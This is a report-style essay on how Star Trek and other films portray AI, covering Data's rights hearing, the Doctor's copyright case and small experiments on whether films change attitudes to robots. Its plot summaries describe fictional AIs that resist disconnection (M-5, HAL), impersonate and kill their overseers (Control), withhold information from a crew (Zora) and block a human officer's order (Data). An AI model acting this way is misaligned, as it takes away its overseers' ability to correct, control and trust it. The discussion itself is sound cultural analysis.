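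"The Ultimate Computer" (1968) is about a machine that takes people's jobs. Starfleet, which runs the *Enterprise*, installs a computer called M-5 on the ship to see whether it can command a starship without human help. It does so well at first that a senior officer calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", academy slang for a part with no useful purpose. Then M-5 treats a war game as a real battle, killing everyone aboard one ship and 53 people aboard another. Its designer, Richard Daystrom, has copied patterns from his own mind into its circuits, and he defends it while having a breakdown. When Kirk asks M-5 what its purpose is, it answers that it must protect lives, accepts that it has committed murder, and shuts itself down.

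The episode aired less than a month before *2001* opened, so American audiences saw two murderous ship's computers that spring. Both fight off attempts to disconnect them, but M-5 gives in to an argument and HAL never does. Like Colossus, the computers Landru, Nomad and M-5 pursue the purpose they were given in a way that would have horrified the people who first gave it to them. But Colossus cannot be persuaded to stop, while Kirk's opponents accept a refutation even when it kills them. This is a hopeful but strange assumption about dangerous machines. A viewer might conclude that a rogue computer always has a flaw in its logic and that a clever person will find it in time.

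In some episodes, the people are at fault rather than the computer. In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), two planets fight a war entirely by computer simulation, and the citizens whom the computer counts as dead walk into disintegration chambers. The computer is only carrying out what both governments agreed to. Kirk destroys it to make the governments choose between a real war and peace.

### An android with a rank

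Data appeared in 1987, in the first episode of *The Next Generation*. He is a lieutenant commander, a graduate of Starfleet Academy and the holder of several medals. Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, had co-written a television film about a benevolent android, *The Questor Tapes*, in 1974, so his favorable view of machines was not new. The larger change was that Data takes orders from a captain and works with about a thousand people, any of whom could object to what he does, whereas Landru ruled a planet and answered to nobody.

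Data is stronger than his colleagues and calculates faster, but he believes he lacks something they have. He paints, keeps a cat and practises telling jokes, usually badly. In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit call his wish to become human "arguably unwarranted". That wish makes him easier for audiences to like. A machine that admires people is much less worrying than one like Samantha in *Her*, who finds them too slow.

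It was unclear whether Starfleet gave Data orders as his employer or as his owner, a question that did not arise with Landru.

### Was Data property?

Melinda Snodgrass, a former lawyer, wrote "The Measure of a Man" (1989) about that question. She was thinking of the 1857 *Dred Scott* case, in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and treated enslaved people as property. According to Gizmodo, she feared the parallel was too strong until her friend, the novelist George R. R. Martin, advised her not to hold back her best idea.

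In the episode, a scientist named Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids. He promises to reassemble him afterwards. Data thinks the procedure is riskier than Maddox admits, and that it would save the facts in his memory but lose what the experiences were like. Maddox then produces an order transferring Data to his command. In private, Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, mentions how useful more androids would be. Data replies that the ship's blind engineer, Geordi La Forge, wears a device that gives him better sight than human eyes, and asks why Starfleet doesn't make every officer swap their eyes for one. Data then resigns to avoid the transfer.

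Maddox replies that Data cannot resign because he belongs to Starfleet. Phillipa Louvois, the local legal officer, finds a precedent and agrees. Picard demands a hearing, but Louvois has no staff, so she assigns Picard to defend Data and William Riker, Data's friend and the ship's first officer, to argue for Maddox. She summarizes her first ruling as "Data is a toaster," according to TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, and that ruling will stand if Riker refuses.

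Riker argues that Data is an object that a man built to serve human needs. He has Data bend a steel bar, removes Data's forearm, and finally switches him off, declaring that Pinocchio's strings have been cut. This proves that Data is a machine, and Picard concedes the point but adds that humans are machines of a different type. To prove that anybody owns Data, Riker also needs the premise that people own whatever they create, and Picard answers that parents create children without owning them.

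Picard changes his defence after talking to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. She observes that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do the dirty work. Maddox hopes to put an android like Data on every starship, and Picard realises that a ruling about Data would decide how people could treat thousands of androids. He argues that calling them property would condemn a race to slavery.

Picard then asks Maddox to define sentience, and Maddox lists intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. He grants that Data is intelligent, since Data can learn and deal with new situations. To show self-awareness, Picard asks Data what he is doing, and Data replies that he is taking part in a hearing to determine his rights and status. Nobody in the room can measure consciousness, and Maddox cannot prove that Picard has it.

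Louvois rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property. WikiTrek's *The Measure of a Man* quotes her as saying that she doesn't know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one, and must allow him "the freedom to explore that question himself". Data formally refuses the procedure, then encourages Maddox to continue his research. Maddox, who has called him "it" for most of the episode, calls him "he".

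Louvois has to rule without knowing whether Data is conscious. Freeing an unfeeling machine would lose Starfleet a research project, while calling a conscious Data property would permit the enslavement of everyone like him. The second mistake is far worse, so she can rule for Data despite her uncertainty. But the argument needs a minimum standard, or it would apply to every machine, and Picard's standard is mostly what Data does and says. That standard is harder to accept now than it was in 1989, because a chatbot given a description of the hearing could easily produce Data's answer, and few people would take this as proof that it was self-aware.

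According to Grech and his co-authors, the philosopher Ned Block used Data as an example in a 2002 paper on consciousness. Data behaves like a person, but his brain has nothing physically in common with a human one. Block argued that we therefore have no good grounds for deciding whether such a being is conscious, however much we learn about how it works.

Lawyers and reviewers have also criticised the hearing. DeCandido (2011), in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, notes that Picard never gets to cross-examine Data and that Riker makes no closing argument. The Legal Geeks' *Data* (2017) starts from the fact that Starfleet is a military organisation and that military courts have limited jurisdiction. A reader commenting on an earlier article on the same site wondered how Starfleet could give orders to a non-person, and how a machine could testify. These questions are fair, since Starfleet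 had admitted Data to its academy and commissioned him, and Maddox had been the only member of the admissions committee to object.

The characters in "The Measure of a Man" are also arguing about more than AI. The Legal Geeks' *The Enterprise Precedent* (2012) discusses the episode mainly through *Dred Scott*, and DeCandido calls it a fight for human rights in which the person concerned happens not to be human. Snodgrass writes in *Snodgrass Measures "Measure of a Man" On Blu-ray* that she conceived it as a story for the original series and wanted to show "the human heart in conflict with itself". A viewer might come away feeling more strongly about slavery without forming a new opinion about computers.

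The ruling also protected less than it seemed to. In "The Offspring" (1990), Data builds a daughter, Lal, and an admiral orders him to hand her over for study. Picard supports Data's refusal, telling the admiral that no officer will have to surrender a child to the state "while I am his captain". Lal's brain fails before they settle the dispute, and the admiral, moved by Data's efforts to save her, helps him.

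### The Doctor's novel

*Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001) featured a hologram instead of an android. The Doctor is an emergency medical program that Starfleet meant to run only for short periods. When the human doctor dies and the ship is stranded far from Earth, the crew has to keep the program running, and the Doctor develops a personality and a taste for opera, and makes friends.

Captain Kathryn Janeway is slow to treat the Doctor as a person. In "Latent Image" (1999), he has time to treat only one of two dying patients with equal chances of survival, and he saves the one who is his friend. He cannot stop reliving the choice, so Janeway deletes his memories of it. When he finds out and breaks down again, she wonders whether the crew had the right to take away a soul they had allowed to develop. She changes her mind and, without any court ruling on his rights, lets him keep the memories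 and work through them.

The Doctor, the holographic physician in *Star Trek: Voyager*, gets a hearing in "Author, Author" (2001). He has written *Photons, Be Free*, an interactive story about a holographic doctor whose crew abuses him, to draw attention to other programs of his model, which Starfleet has reassigned to scrubbing and mining. His crew recognise themselves in the villains and object. He agrees to revise the story, but the publisher has already released the first draft and says that a hologram has no rights over it.

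Janeway challenges this before an arbitrator. The security officer, Tuvok, argues that the Doctor has the same rights as any other artist, and the publisher answers that the Doctor is only a program, like a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's food. Tuvok replies that he has never met a replicator that could compose music, paint or perform microsurgery (Busser, 2020, *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright*). The crew also testify to the Doctor's individuality, citing times he disobeyed orders.

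The arbitrator declines to declare the Doctor a person, but rules that he is an artist because the law defines an artist as someone who creates an original work. He orders the publisher to recall every copy. Four months later, two holograms are still working in a processing plant, where one recommends the book to the other.

DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, likes this limited victory but finds it maddening that nobody in the episode mentions Data's case, since lawyers depend on precedent. The omission makes some sense if the two rulings were on different questions. Louvois could give Data the right to refuse something, and the arbitrator could give the Doctor control over something he had made, without defining a person.

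Real law has been less favorable to machines. Busser quotes the US Copyright Office's 2019 guidance, under which the office refuses to register works that a machine creates without sufficient human involvement. A federal appeals court upheld the need for a human author in 2025. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that legal personhood for AI has become a practical question, and notes that companies and even ecosystems already have it. But *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending it.

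The 2025 paper distinguishes two kinds of personhood. One is a convenient legal fiction, like a company's, that gives victims somebody to sue. The other belongs to beings with fundamental rights, and the paper describes a growing consensus that any good reason for AI personhood would be a reason for this kind. Katherine Forrest, a judge whose essay the paper discusses, thinks evidence of sentience might force courts to consider giving an AI rights like a human's or protections like an animal's. Picard would have agreed, but he would still have had to say what counts as evidence of sentience.

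### An android without his ethics

Data's brother, Lore, is physically almost identical to him. Their creator, Noonien Soong, built Lore first, and Lore never adapted to his ethical program. In "Datalore" (1988), he tries to feed the *Enterprise* crew to a creature that lives on other life forms.

Lore returns in "Descent" (1993) as the leader of some of the Borg. The Borg are part machine and part flesh, and they turn their captives into drones who share one mind. This is a direct example of the fear of inhumanity that Cave and Dihal describe. Lore switches off Data's ethical program and sends him feelings of anger and hatred. Data then performs dangerous experiments on La Forge, his best friend. The prisoners restart the program, and Data shoots and deactivates Lore.

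The Borg that Lore leads are also a result of Picard's good intentions. In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew cut a drone off from the others and he starts to think for himself. Picard plans to send him back with a program that would destroy the collective, but decides he cannot use an individual as a weapon. The drone's new sense of self spreads through his ship and leaves the others confused and leaderless, and Lore takes them over. An admiral tells Picard he should have used the program.

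Grech and colleagues take a warning from stories like these: a machine that behaves well because of its program will stop doing so when somebody changes that program. In the two-part *Voyager* story "Equinox" (1999), another stranded crew deletes the ethics of its holographic doctor, who then helps them kill aliens for fuel. They do the same to *Voyager*'s Doctor, who interrogates a friend without caring what it does to her. He later complains that anyone can turn him into Mister Hyde by flicking a switch. In "Darkling" (1997), he alters his own program by copying traits he admires from historical figures, and acquires their cruelty as well.

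They are right about tampering, but they also conclude that even *Star Trek*'s best machines cannot be trusted with independence. Yet the stories give at least as much reason to distrust the people who control the machines. The humans on the *Equinox* started killing the aliens without anyone altering their minds, and Data's ethical program finally stopped him.

The crew takes Lore apart, which is what Maddox wanted to do to Data, and nobody holds a hearing. Lore has killed people and is still dangerous, so a court might well have allowed it, but in this case the right that Picard fought for depended on good behaviour.

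### Control, Zora and the ban on synthetic people

Some later series are much closer to the dystopian films. In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019), Starfleet's intelligence branch relies on a program called Control to assess threats. Control kills the officers who run the branch, impersonates them, and takes over the body of a captain. It tries to obtain a huge archive collected by an ancient alien life form, because the data would make it fully conscious. A visitor from the future reveals that Control will then destroy all intelligent life in the galaxy. The crew cannot delete the archive, so they take it nine centuries into the future, out of Control's reach.

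The archive then merges with the *Discovery*'s own computer, which becomes conscious and names itself Zora. The writers gave her a gentle personality, though she is formed partly from the archive that might have completed Control. In "...But to Connect" (2021), Zora finds the location of a dangerous alien species but withholds it because she is afraid for the crew. Like HAL, she is keeping information from her crew, and one officer who remembers Control is frightened of her.

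Starfleet's rules forbid building a conscious AI into a ship. An official named Kovich assesses Zora and decides that she is a new life form, so the crew offers her a place in Starfleet as a specialist. She accepts, with the same duties and chain of command as everyone else. This goes further than the ruling on Data, who was already an officer and only won the right to leave. Her new position also brings hardship, as in the series finale (2024), when she obeys a Starfleet order to wait alone in deep space for an unknown length of time.

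*Star Trek: Picard* (2020–23) starts from the opposite outcome. Androids working at a shipyard on Mars have killed more than 92,000 people, and the Federation, the alliance of planets that Starfleet serves, has banned synthetic beings. Maddox has lost his laboratory. Picard discovers that Romulan agents sabotaged the androids because they feared that artificial life would one day wipe out all other life. The Federation lifts the ban at the end of the first season, after an android named Soji decides not to summon machines that would have done so.

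Before the attack, the androids on Mars did hard labour while their human colleagues mocked them. They are the disposable creatures Guinan warned about, two decades after Louvois ruled in Data's favour. The series suggests that one good ruling did little to change how people used machines. It also shows a government making policy in response to one terrible event while mistaken about who caused it.

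The comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks* (2020–24) treated the old plots as a running joke. Its characters find that Landru's planet has gone back to worshipping the computer, and an admiral's fleet of automated ships turns on him much as M-5 did. In *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*, which began in January 2026, a hologram named SAM is a cadet, sent by her own people to learn about organic beings. The Doctor from *Voyager*, now about eight hundred years older, is on the staff. Data's admission to the academy had required a committee vote, but in the new series a hologram's place there is part of the premise.

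### Loyal robots and the institutions of Star Trek

*Star Trek*'s optimism about AI comes from how people respond to it, not from the safety of its machines. Its writers have shown AI ruling planets and killing billions, and in almost every series a program goes wrong. But people hold hearings, appoint someone to argue the other side, and can change the rules when they have made a mistake. A machine that joins the crew has duties as well as rights, and may refuse an order for the same reasons as a human officer.

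Dihal worried that a machine humanlike enough to fulfil our hopes could also decide not to. *Star Trek*'s best answer is to give the machine that choice openly and rely on friendship and a fair legal system to lead it to choose well.

The setting also removes one of the most common fears about AI, that it will cost people their income. In the Federation, replicators supply food and goods, and Picard tells a twentieth-century financier in "The Neutral Zone" (1988) that people have outgrown the desire for possessions. Data can do the work of several officers, but nobody on the *Enterprise* loses a wage as a result. Kirk's humiliation by M-5 shows that people could still fear being useless, and the holograms in the mines show that somebody still does the unpleasant jobs. But viewers who envy the crew's life with Data are also envying the Federation's economy, and the series never explains in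 much detail how anyone built it.

Hollywood's loyal robots live in harsher worlds than Star Trek's. In *Star Wars* (1977), R2-D2 is braver than most of the humans, but traders sell him to a farmer who plans to wipe his memory, and a barman refuses to serve droids. The heroes love him but never question how droids are treated. In *WALL-E* (2008), a rubbish-collecting robot helps humanity return to Earth, while the ship's autopilot, under a secret order never to return, tries to stop it. The captain wins by switching the autopilot off, and no one has to decide what people owe WALL-E.

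An exchange in *Interstellar* (2014) closely matches the dispute in the trial Snodgrass wrote. The robot TARS, whose honesty and humour the crew can adjust by percentage, must drop into a black hole to collect data. A scientist protests that they cannot ask this of him, and the pilot replies that TARS is a robot, so nobody needs to ask. TARS goes cheerfully. The film portrays him as an excellent colleague but gives no sign that he could have refused.

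Roz, the robot in *The Wild Robot* (2024), has more of a will of her own. She is a household helper who washes up on an island with no people and overrides her programming to raise an orphaned gosling. Her manufacturer sends machines to recover her. After a battle, she goes back with them to protect the animals, and keeps her memories by her own effort. Audiences will probably want the company to leave her alone, but the film shows no court or law that could make it do so.

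These films and *Star Trek* are optimistic by this report's definition, yet they could encourage different policy attitudes. Someone who loves R2-D2 might trust a well-made machine and see no need for new laws, while someone who admires Picard's defence of Data might want courts and officials to prepare for AI, and might even distrust a company that calls its robots loyal.

### The computer that Google and Amazon wanted to build

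The *Enterprise* also has an AI computer, which answers questions, opens doors and makes tea. The actress Majel Barrett provided its calm voice for most of the franchise. In 2013 Amit Singhal, then the head of search at Google, said at the South by Southwest festival that the search engine's destiny was to become the *Star Trek* computer. David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, named the same computer as the inspiration for the Echo, the speaker with which Amazon launched its assistant Alexa in 2014. Amazon later let owners wake the device by saying "Computer". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, a lifelong fan, had a small part as an alien in *Star Trek Beyond* (2016).

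The University of Toronto's *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!* describes how Benett Axtell, a doctoral student, and her supervisor Cosmin Munteanu studied how the computers work in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Axtell read transcripts containing 69,355 lines of dialogue and found 1,372 exchanges between characters and the ship's computers, which she sorted into seven categories, including commands, questions, passwords and conversation. She chose a long-running series because it would include dull tasks, such as ordering a drink, as well as dramatic ones.

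She found that 95% of the exchanges were brief and functional. Characters say "Deck Five" to the lift, for example, without thanking it. The computer often does what the person asked without a spoken answer, and it relies on context and other signals besides speech. The characters want much the same things from it as Alexa's owners want from Alexa, mostly entertainment and control of the things around them, though the *Enterprise*'s computer can also analyse an alien life form.

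Axtell concluded that companies trying to make voice assistants sound as much as possible like human conversation may have misjudged what people want. But screenwriters have their own reasons for brevity, since an episode lasts about 45 minutes and casual conversation with the computer would take time from the plot. The study describes the computer that the writers imagined, and can only suggest what people would like to own.

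The industry has since moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 2024 demonstration, with its dramatic voice and reference to *Her*, promoted companionship as well as answers, and Amazon launched a more conversational Alexa in 2025. Hackaday (2025) suggests that people who grew up wanting to talk to a computer like Picard's may be less happy than they expected now that they can.

At least one episode of *The Next Generation* raises the question of how people should treat everyday machines. In "Q Who" (1989), a young engineer says "please" to a replicator, and La Forge tells her that people don't usually do that with food dispensers. She replies that working with so much artificial intelligence can be dehumanising, and that a little courtesy might help. The crew had fought for Data's freedom a few months earlier, but nobody explains why they treat him as a colleague and the replicator as an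 appliance.

In "The Quality of Life" (1992), the android Data comes to believe that some small repair robots are alive after one refuses to enter a tunnel that is about to explode. When Riker orders the crew to use them as bombs to save Picard and La Forge, Data blocks the order, risking his friends' lives for machines that everyone else considers tools. When asked, the robots find another way to save the two men, and one robot dies in the process.

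### Star Trek's viewers

None of this shows that the series changed anybody's mind about AI. "The Measure of a Man" had a Nielsen rating of 11.3, meaning about one in nine American homes with a television tuned in, and a computer ethics course at the University of Kentucky has since used it as lecture material. Neither fact measures the episode's effect on viewers' opinions. Munteanu believes that *Star Trek* has made people, including those who are not fans, expect too much of voice technology because its ideas are so widespread in the media. He may be right, but he and Axtell studied the scripts and did not study audiences.

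No study appears to have isolated the effect of *Star Trek* on what its viewers think about AI. Comparing fans with everyone else would not isolate it, because people who choose to watch the show may already think differently about AI. Axtell and Munteanu, who call themselves the Trekkies of their laboratory, are not typical viewers, and Singhal might have wanted to build a talking search engine even if he had never seen the show.

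*Star Trek* is also hard to treat as a single influence because its portrayal of AI varies between series. Viewers who grew up on Kirk saw computers that had to be destroyed, those who grew up on Picard saw the android Data win a court case, and newcomers in 2019 would have started with Control, the hostile AI in *Discovery*. A survey question about whether people watch *Star Trek* would put all three in the same group.

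Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of one episode. They could randomly assign half of a group to watch "The Measure of a Man" and the other half to watch an episode of the same series in which Data hardly appears. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone how dangerous AI is and whether a conscious machine should have legal rights. Picard's argument is about rights, so it might change viewers' answers to the second question but not the first.

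## Robot and Frank and other films shown to volunteers

Researchers have run a few experiments of this kind, though apparently none with *Star Trek*. Most are small, and most are about robots. In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment with a feature film about AI, and the newest studies use much shorter material.

The closest thing to a story is a recording of under two minutes, used in *Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar* (2026). Participants heard a description in Japanese of a golem, an artificial being from legend. After the same neutral introduction, some heard that the golem had defended a village from bandits, and others that it had turned on the villagers. The golem was equally strong, obedient and calm in both versions, which differed only in what it did. People who heard the good version felt more in control of a golem's body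 in virtual reality, but this doesn't show whether their opinion of AI changed.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports an experiment closer to the subject. Volunteers read one of two matched descriptions of Corion, an invented assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In one, Corion stops its calculations to read about wind and heat, then keeps reading about the world for a long time. The researchers then measured how strongly readers believed that Corion had a mind and could feel. The descriptions are a kind of science fiction, but they have no plot and nobody is in danger.

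Other recent experiments use non-fiction. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a "Doomsday" packet of articles about large-scale risks, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* uses news headlines that ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times*. Bottan and Preuss planned to show 1,500 people educational videos about technology and jobs in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026). The main evidence on the effects of a whole feature film is about ten years old.

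### The jewel thief and his robot carer

*Robot and Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief whose memory is failing. His son gives him a humanlike robot to look after him. Frank resents it, then grows fond of it and teaches it to help him steal. The portrayal is optimistic because the robot is good for Frank, although the thefts harm his neighbours.

Appel, Krause and colleagues (2016), in *Meaning Through Fiction*, thought that people find a new technology unsettling when they cannot make sense of it, and that a story can help by showing what the technology does and how people might live with it. They randomly assigned 65 people from introductory social science classes to watch either *Robot and Frank* or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both films are science fiction, run for almost the same time and had the same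 IMDb rating, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* is not about robots.

Three people did not finish the study, and the researchers removed six more who had already seen or heard of one of the films. That left 56, of whom 29 had watched *Robot and Frank* and 27 the other film. Forty-one were women, and the average age was 21. They watched in groups of five to eighteen and then filled in a questionnaire. About two weeks later, they answered most of the same questions online.

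The questionnaire measured three things on five-point scales. Concept clarity was how well people thought they understood what a humanlike robot could do for the elderly. The link with the self was how well such a robot fitted their principles and self-image. Willingness was whether they could imagine using one, for a relative or for themselves in old age. The researchers expected the film to increase concept clarity, which would strengthen the link with the self, which would in turn increase willingness.

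| | Straight after the film | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the film on concept clarity | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rise in link with the self per point of clarity | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Rise in willingness per point of link with the self | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Indirect effect (the three steps multiplied) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Direct effect of the film on willingness | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Total effect of the film on willingness | 0.16 | 0.12 |

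The total effect is the gap in average willingness between the two audiences. It was 0.16 of a point, which could easily be chance, so people who saw *Robot and Frank* were not clearly more willing to use a robot than people who saw a film about time travel. The direct effect, which is the film's effect on willingness that did not pass through clarity or the link with the self, was close to zero. Only the indirect effect was statistically significant.

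Judging by the figures, something about *Robot and Frank* also put people off. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect and all the indirect ones. The direct effect and the full chain add up to 0.33, but the total was 0.16, so the routes that pass through just one of the two intermediate measures must have lowered willingness by about 0.17. Appel and colleagues plausibly suggest that understanding a robot carer better can also make people like the idea less. After watching the film, a student who had never thought about the subject may be able to picture a machine managing an old man's day, and may dislike the prospect.

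### What 56 students can show

The sample was large enough to detect the effect on clarity. A full point on a five-point scale is a large difference, more than four times its margin of statistical error, and the film probably caused it because volunteers were assigned at random. The effect is not very surprising, since one of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and half the volunteers had just watched a robot do chores.

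The sample was much too small to show whether the film changed willingness. Allowing for chance, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. An experiment of this size would detect an effect four times out of five only if the film raised willingness by about 0.7 of a point. If the true effect was the observed 0.16, the researchers would have needed about a thousand volunteers. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small to find a total effect, and cite statistical work showing that an indirect effect is often easier to detect.

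But the indirect effect is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the film, not the clarity or the link with the self, so the later steps in the chain are correlations, with the same weakness as a poll of science fiction fans. Students who already liked robots may have felt both closer to them and more willing to use them, whichever film they saw. The last two measures also overlap, since somebody who is "reluctant to imagine" robots supporting old people is bound to give a low score for using one.

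The design has two further problems. Unlike the other film, *Robot and Frank* is about old age and dementia as well as robots, so any change in viewers' opinions about care might have come from the portrayal of Frank rather than the robot. People who watch together also laugh or fidget together, which makes their answers less independent than the analysis assumes.

### The same robot in a story and in a leaflet

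A control film without robots cannot separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information in it. An earlier experiment separated the two better. In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (2013), Mara, Appel and colleagues tested 75 visitors to the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria. Some read a one-page science fiction story about a robot called Telenoid, some read a one-page leaflet about it, and some read nothing. Both texts covered the robot's appearance, functions and purpose, which included helping old people keep in touch with their families.

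Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot, Telenoid, on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. Telenoid is about the size of a puppet and passes on the voice and expressions of a human operator. The operator, a museum employee, asked everyone the same kind of question, such as how they had travelled there, and did not know what each visitor had read.

On a seven-point scale, people who had read the story rated the Telenoid robot's usefulness at 5.24 on average, compared with 4.50 for those who had read the leaflet and 3.92 for those who had read nothing. Their willingness to have one at home averaged 3.95, or about neutral, compared with 2.74 and 2.94. The leaflet covered the same points as the story but made people no more willing to have the robot at home than reading nothing did.

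Mara and Appel used the same experiment in a second paper, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), to study the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots that look almost human make people uneasy. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), visitors who read the story found Telenoid more humanlike, more appealing and less eerie than the other visitors did. Because both papers use the same participants, they count as one piece of evidence.

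This is the best evidence that a story can do something a plain description cannot, but whether it applies to AI is less clear. A person was speaking through Telenoid throughout, so visitors were judging a strange-looking device for talking to another person. They had also chosen to visit a technology museum, and they answered the questions within minutes of putting the robot down. The story was friendly and written to introduce the robot. The study did not include a story in which somebody used Telenoid to impersonate a dead relative, which might have had the opposite effect.

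### Sympathy for one machine

In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt randomly assigned American students to watch one of three lengths of a dystopian clip from "White Christmas", an episode of the series *Black Mirror*. In the episode, a company copies a woman's mind to make a personal assistant for her home, and the copy believes she is the real woman. The shortest clip, at four and a half minutes, ends after the copy learns what she is. The next continues through her training, in which the company leaves her alone with nothing to do for what feels to her like weeks. The longest, at about twelve minutes, also shows her running the household.

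Students who saw the longest clip, which showed more of the copy's suffering, felt more sympathy and concern for her than those who saw the shortest. But the three groups gave much the same answers when Brandt asked about conscious AI in general, including whether humanity would be better off with it, whether people should be able to own it, and how likely it was to ever exist.

Brandt had no control group that watched a different film or no film, so a change in the first few minutes, when everyone was watching the same scene, would not show up. Brandt also dropped 67 of the 169 students who started the online survey because their answers were incomplete. If students who found the longer clips too unpleasant were more likely to give up, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

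The result suggests a limit to narrative transportation. An absorbing story may change how people feel about its characters without changing their general opinions, much as someone can love R2-D2 and still distrust robots.

### Optimists and sceptics at the same film

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different viewers. *AI trust and AI fears* (Polonski, 2018) describes a December 2017 experiment in which Polonski, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues showed people films including *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Before and after, participants answered questions about which everyday tasks they would hand over to an AI assistant. Optimists became keener to automate their lives, while sceptics became more guarded and more willing to resist AI tools that their friends and families used. It made no difference whether the film portrayed AI positively or negatively.

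Polonski attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already thinks. If he is right, a film could change many people's views without changing the average. That might have happened with *Robot and Frank*, but Appel and colleagues did not ask their volunteers about robots beforehand, so they could not separate the optimists from the sceptics.

The finding is hard to assess because the article does not give the number of participants or any other figures. It also mentions no comparison group that watched something unrelated, which matters because people's views may become more extreme just from thinking about a subject for two hours. In the finding's favour, chance alone usually has the opposite effect, since people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time.

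Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the English-language research, describes a 2024 study by Kumar and Rukmini in which 128 engineering students answered questions after watching science fiction films and reading an article about humans and robots. About 77% thought that mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030, and nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Kumar and Rukmini argue that science fiction actively shapes such worries. Pintér objects that nobody knows what the students thought before the films, which a before-and-after design would have recorded, or whether the science fiction fans among them differed from the rest. The criticism is fair because engineering students in 2024 might well have expected the same without seeing any film.

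### How long the effects last

Most of these studies questioned people once, within minutes, so priming could explain a good part of their results. The most valuable feature of the *Robot and Frank* study is therefore its second round, which the volunteers answered an average of 16 days after the film. Priming could hardly last that long, yet the gap in clarity between the two audiences had barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.97.

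*Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (Dorfling, 2020), a master's thesis from the University of South Africa, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It combines an analysis of two films with a survey about each. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer tries to take control of humanity for its own good and a more independent robot helps to stop it. In *Chappie* (2015), a gang brings up a police robot that has become conscious. Dorfling found that the films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterwards, but only briefly, and had little influence on what viewers feared or expected from AI. Instead, people used the films to help them picture ideas about AI that they had picked up elsewhere.

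The two studies mostly measured different things. Viewers of *Robot and Frank* gained an understanding of what a robot carer might do, and it lasted for two weeks. They were no more willing than the control group to use one on either occasion, so there was no overall change in attitude to fade. Dorfling found a short-lived effect on attitudes. Together, the studies suggest that the picture a film gives viewers lasts longer than the mood. If so, a film that persuaded nobody at the time could still matter years later by supplying the image that comes to mind when somebody mentions AI.

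This is still a guess based on one small experiment and one thesis. Volunteers who answer the same questions twice may also remember their first answers and repeat them. Mara and colleagues cite a study by Appel and Tobias Richter from the previous decade, in which a fictional story became more persuasive over time. One possible explanation is that people remember a claim after they have forgotten that it came from a story. Nobody seems to have questioned viewers of a film about AI after six months or a year, intervals that would matter for public opinion.

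### One film and a lifetime of films

A two-hour experiment cannot reproduce cultivation, and its length is only part of the reason. The German students who watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* had presumably grown up with many of the same films as everyone else, so they had already seen robots on screen. The experiment therefore measured the effect of one more film. Just as a trial that gave smokers one extra cigarette would show very little about smoking, a null result with one film does not prove that a lifetime of them has no effect.

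Researchers also cannot estimate the effect of seeing many films by multiplying the effect of one. The tenth killer-robot film may frighten people less than the first because they have learnt how such stories go, but it may also confirm an impression that the first nine created.

Volunteers who did not choose their film may also react differently from a real audience. If *The Terminator* alarms people who dislike science fiction but only entertains people who love it, it would cause alarm in an experiment on a mixed group of volunteers. It would cause hardly any in ordinary life, because the people it alarms would not buy a ticket. Researchers could study this by letting a random half of the volunteers pick a film and assigning films to the rest. Comparing the two halves would show whether a film has a different effect on people who want to see it than on people who don't.

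Films are also hard to compare. If *Ex Machina* worried people more than *Robot and Frank*, the cause could be the robot's behaviour, the music or the locked doors. The golem experiment avoided this problem by keeping the character and its abilities the same and changing only what it did. Researchers could do the same for AI by shooting a short film with two endings.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, discuss a related type of experiment, in which researchers simulate a future technology and record how people react to it. They suspect that scientists have avoided such work because its validity is easy to attack, and they suggest limiting the kinds of technology it covers and making the simulations more immersive. A more lifelike experience can make recruitment harder, however. Appel and colleagues attributed their small sample partly to the difficulty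 of recruiting people for a session of about two hours and a second survey. A clip is cheaper to test on a thousand people but is further from what audiences see in a cinema.

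## Terminator images in the debate over autonomous weapons

The effect of a word or a single picture on public views is easier to test than that of a film, and the debate over autonomous weapons uses both the label "killer robots" and the image of the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person approving each strike. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot watching a screen decides when to fire. Military writers describe this pilot as "in the loop". Someone who only supervises a machine and can stop it is "on the loop". A fully autonomous weapon has no one in either role.

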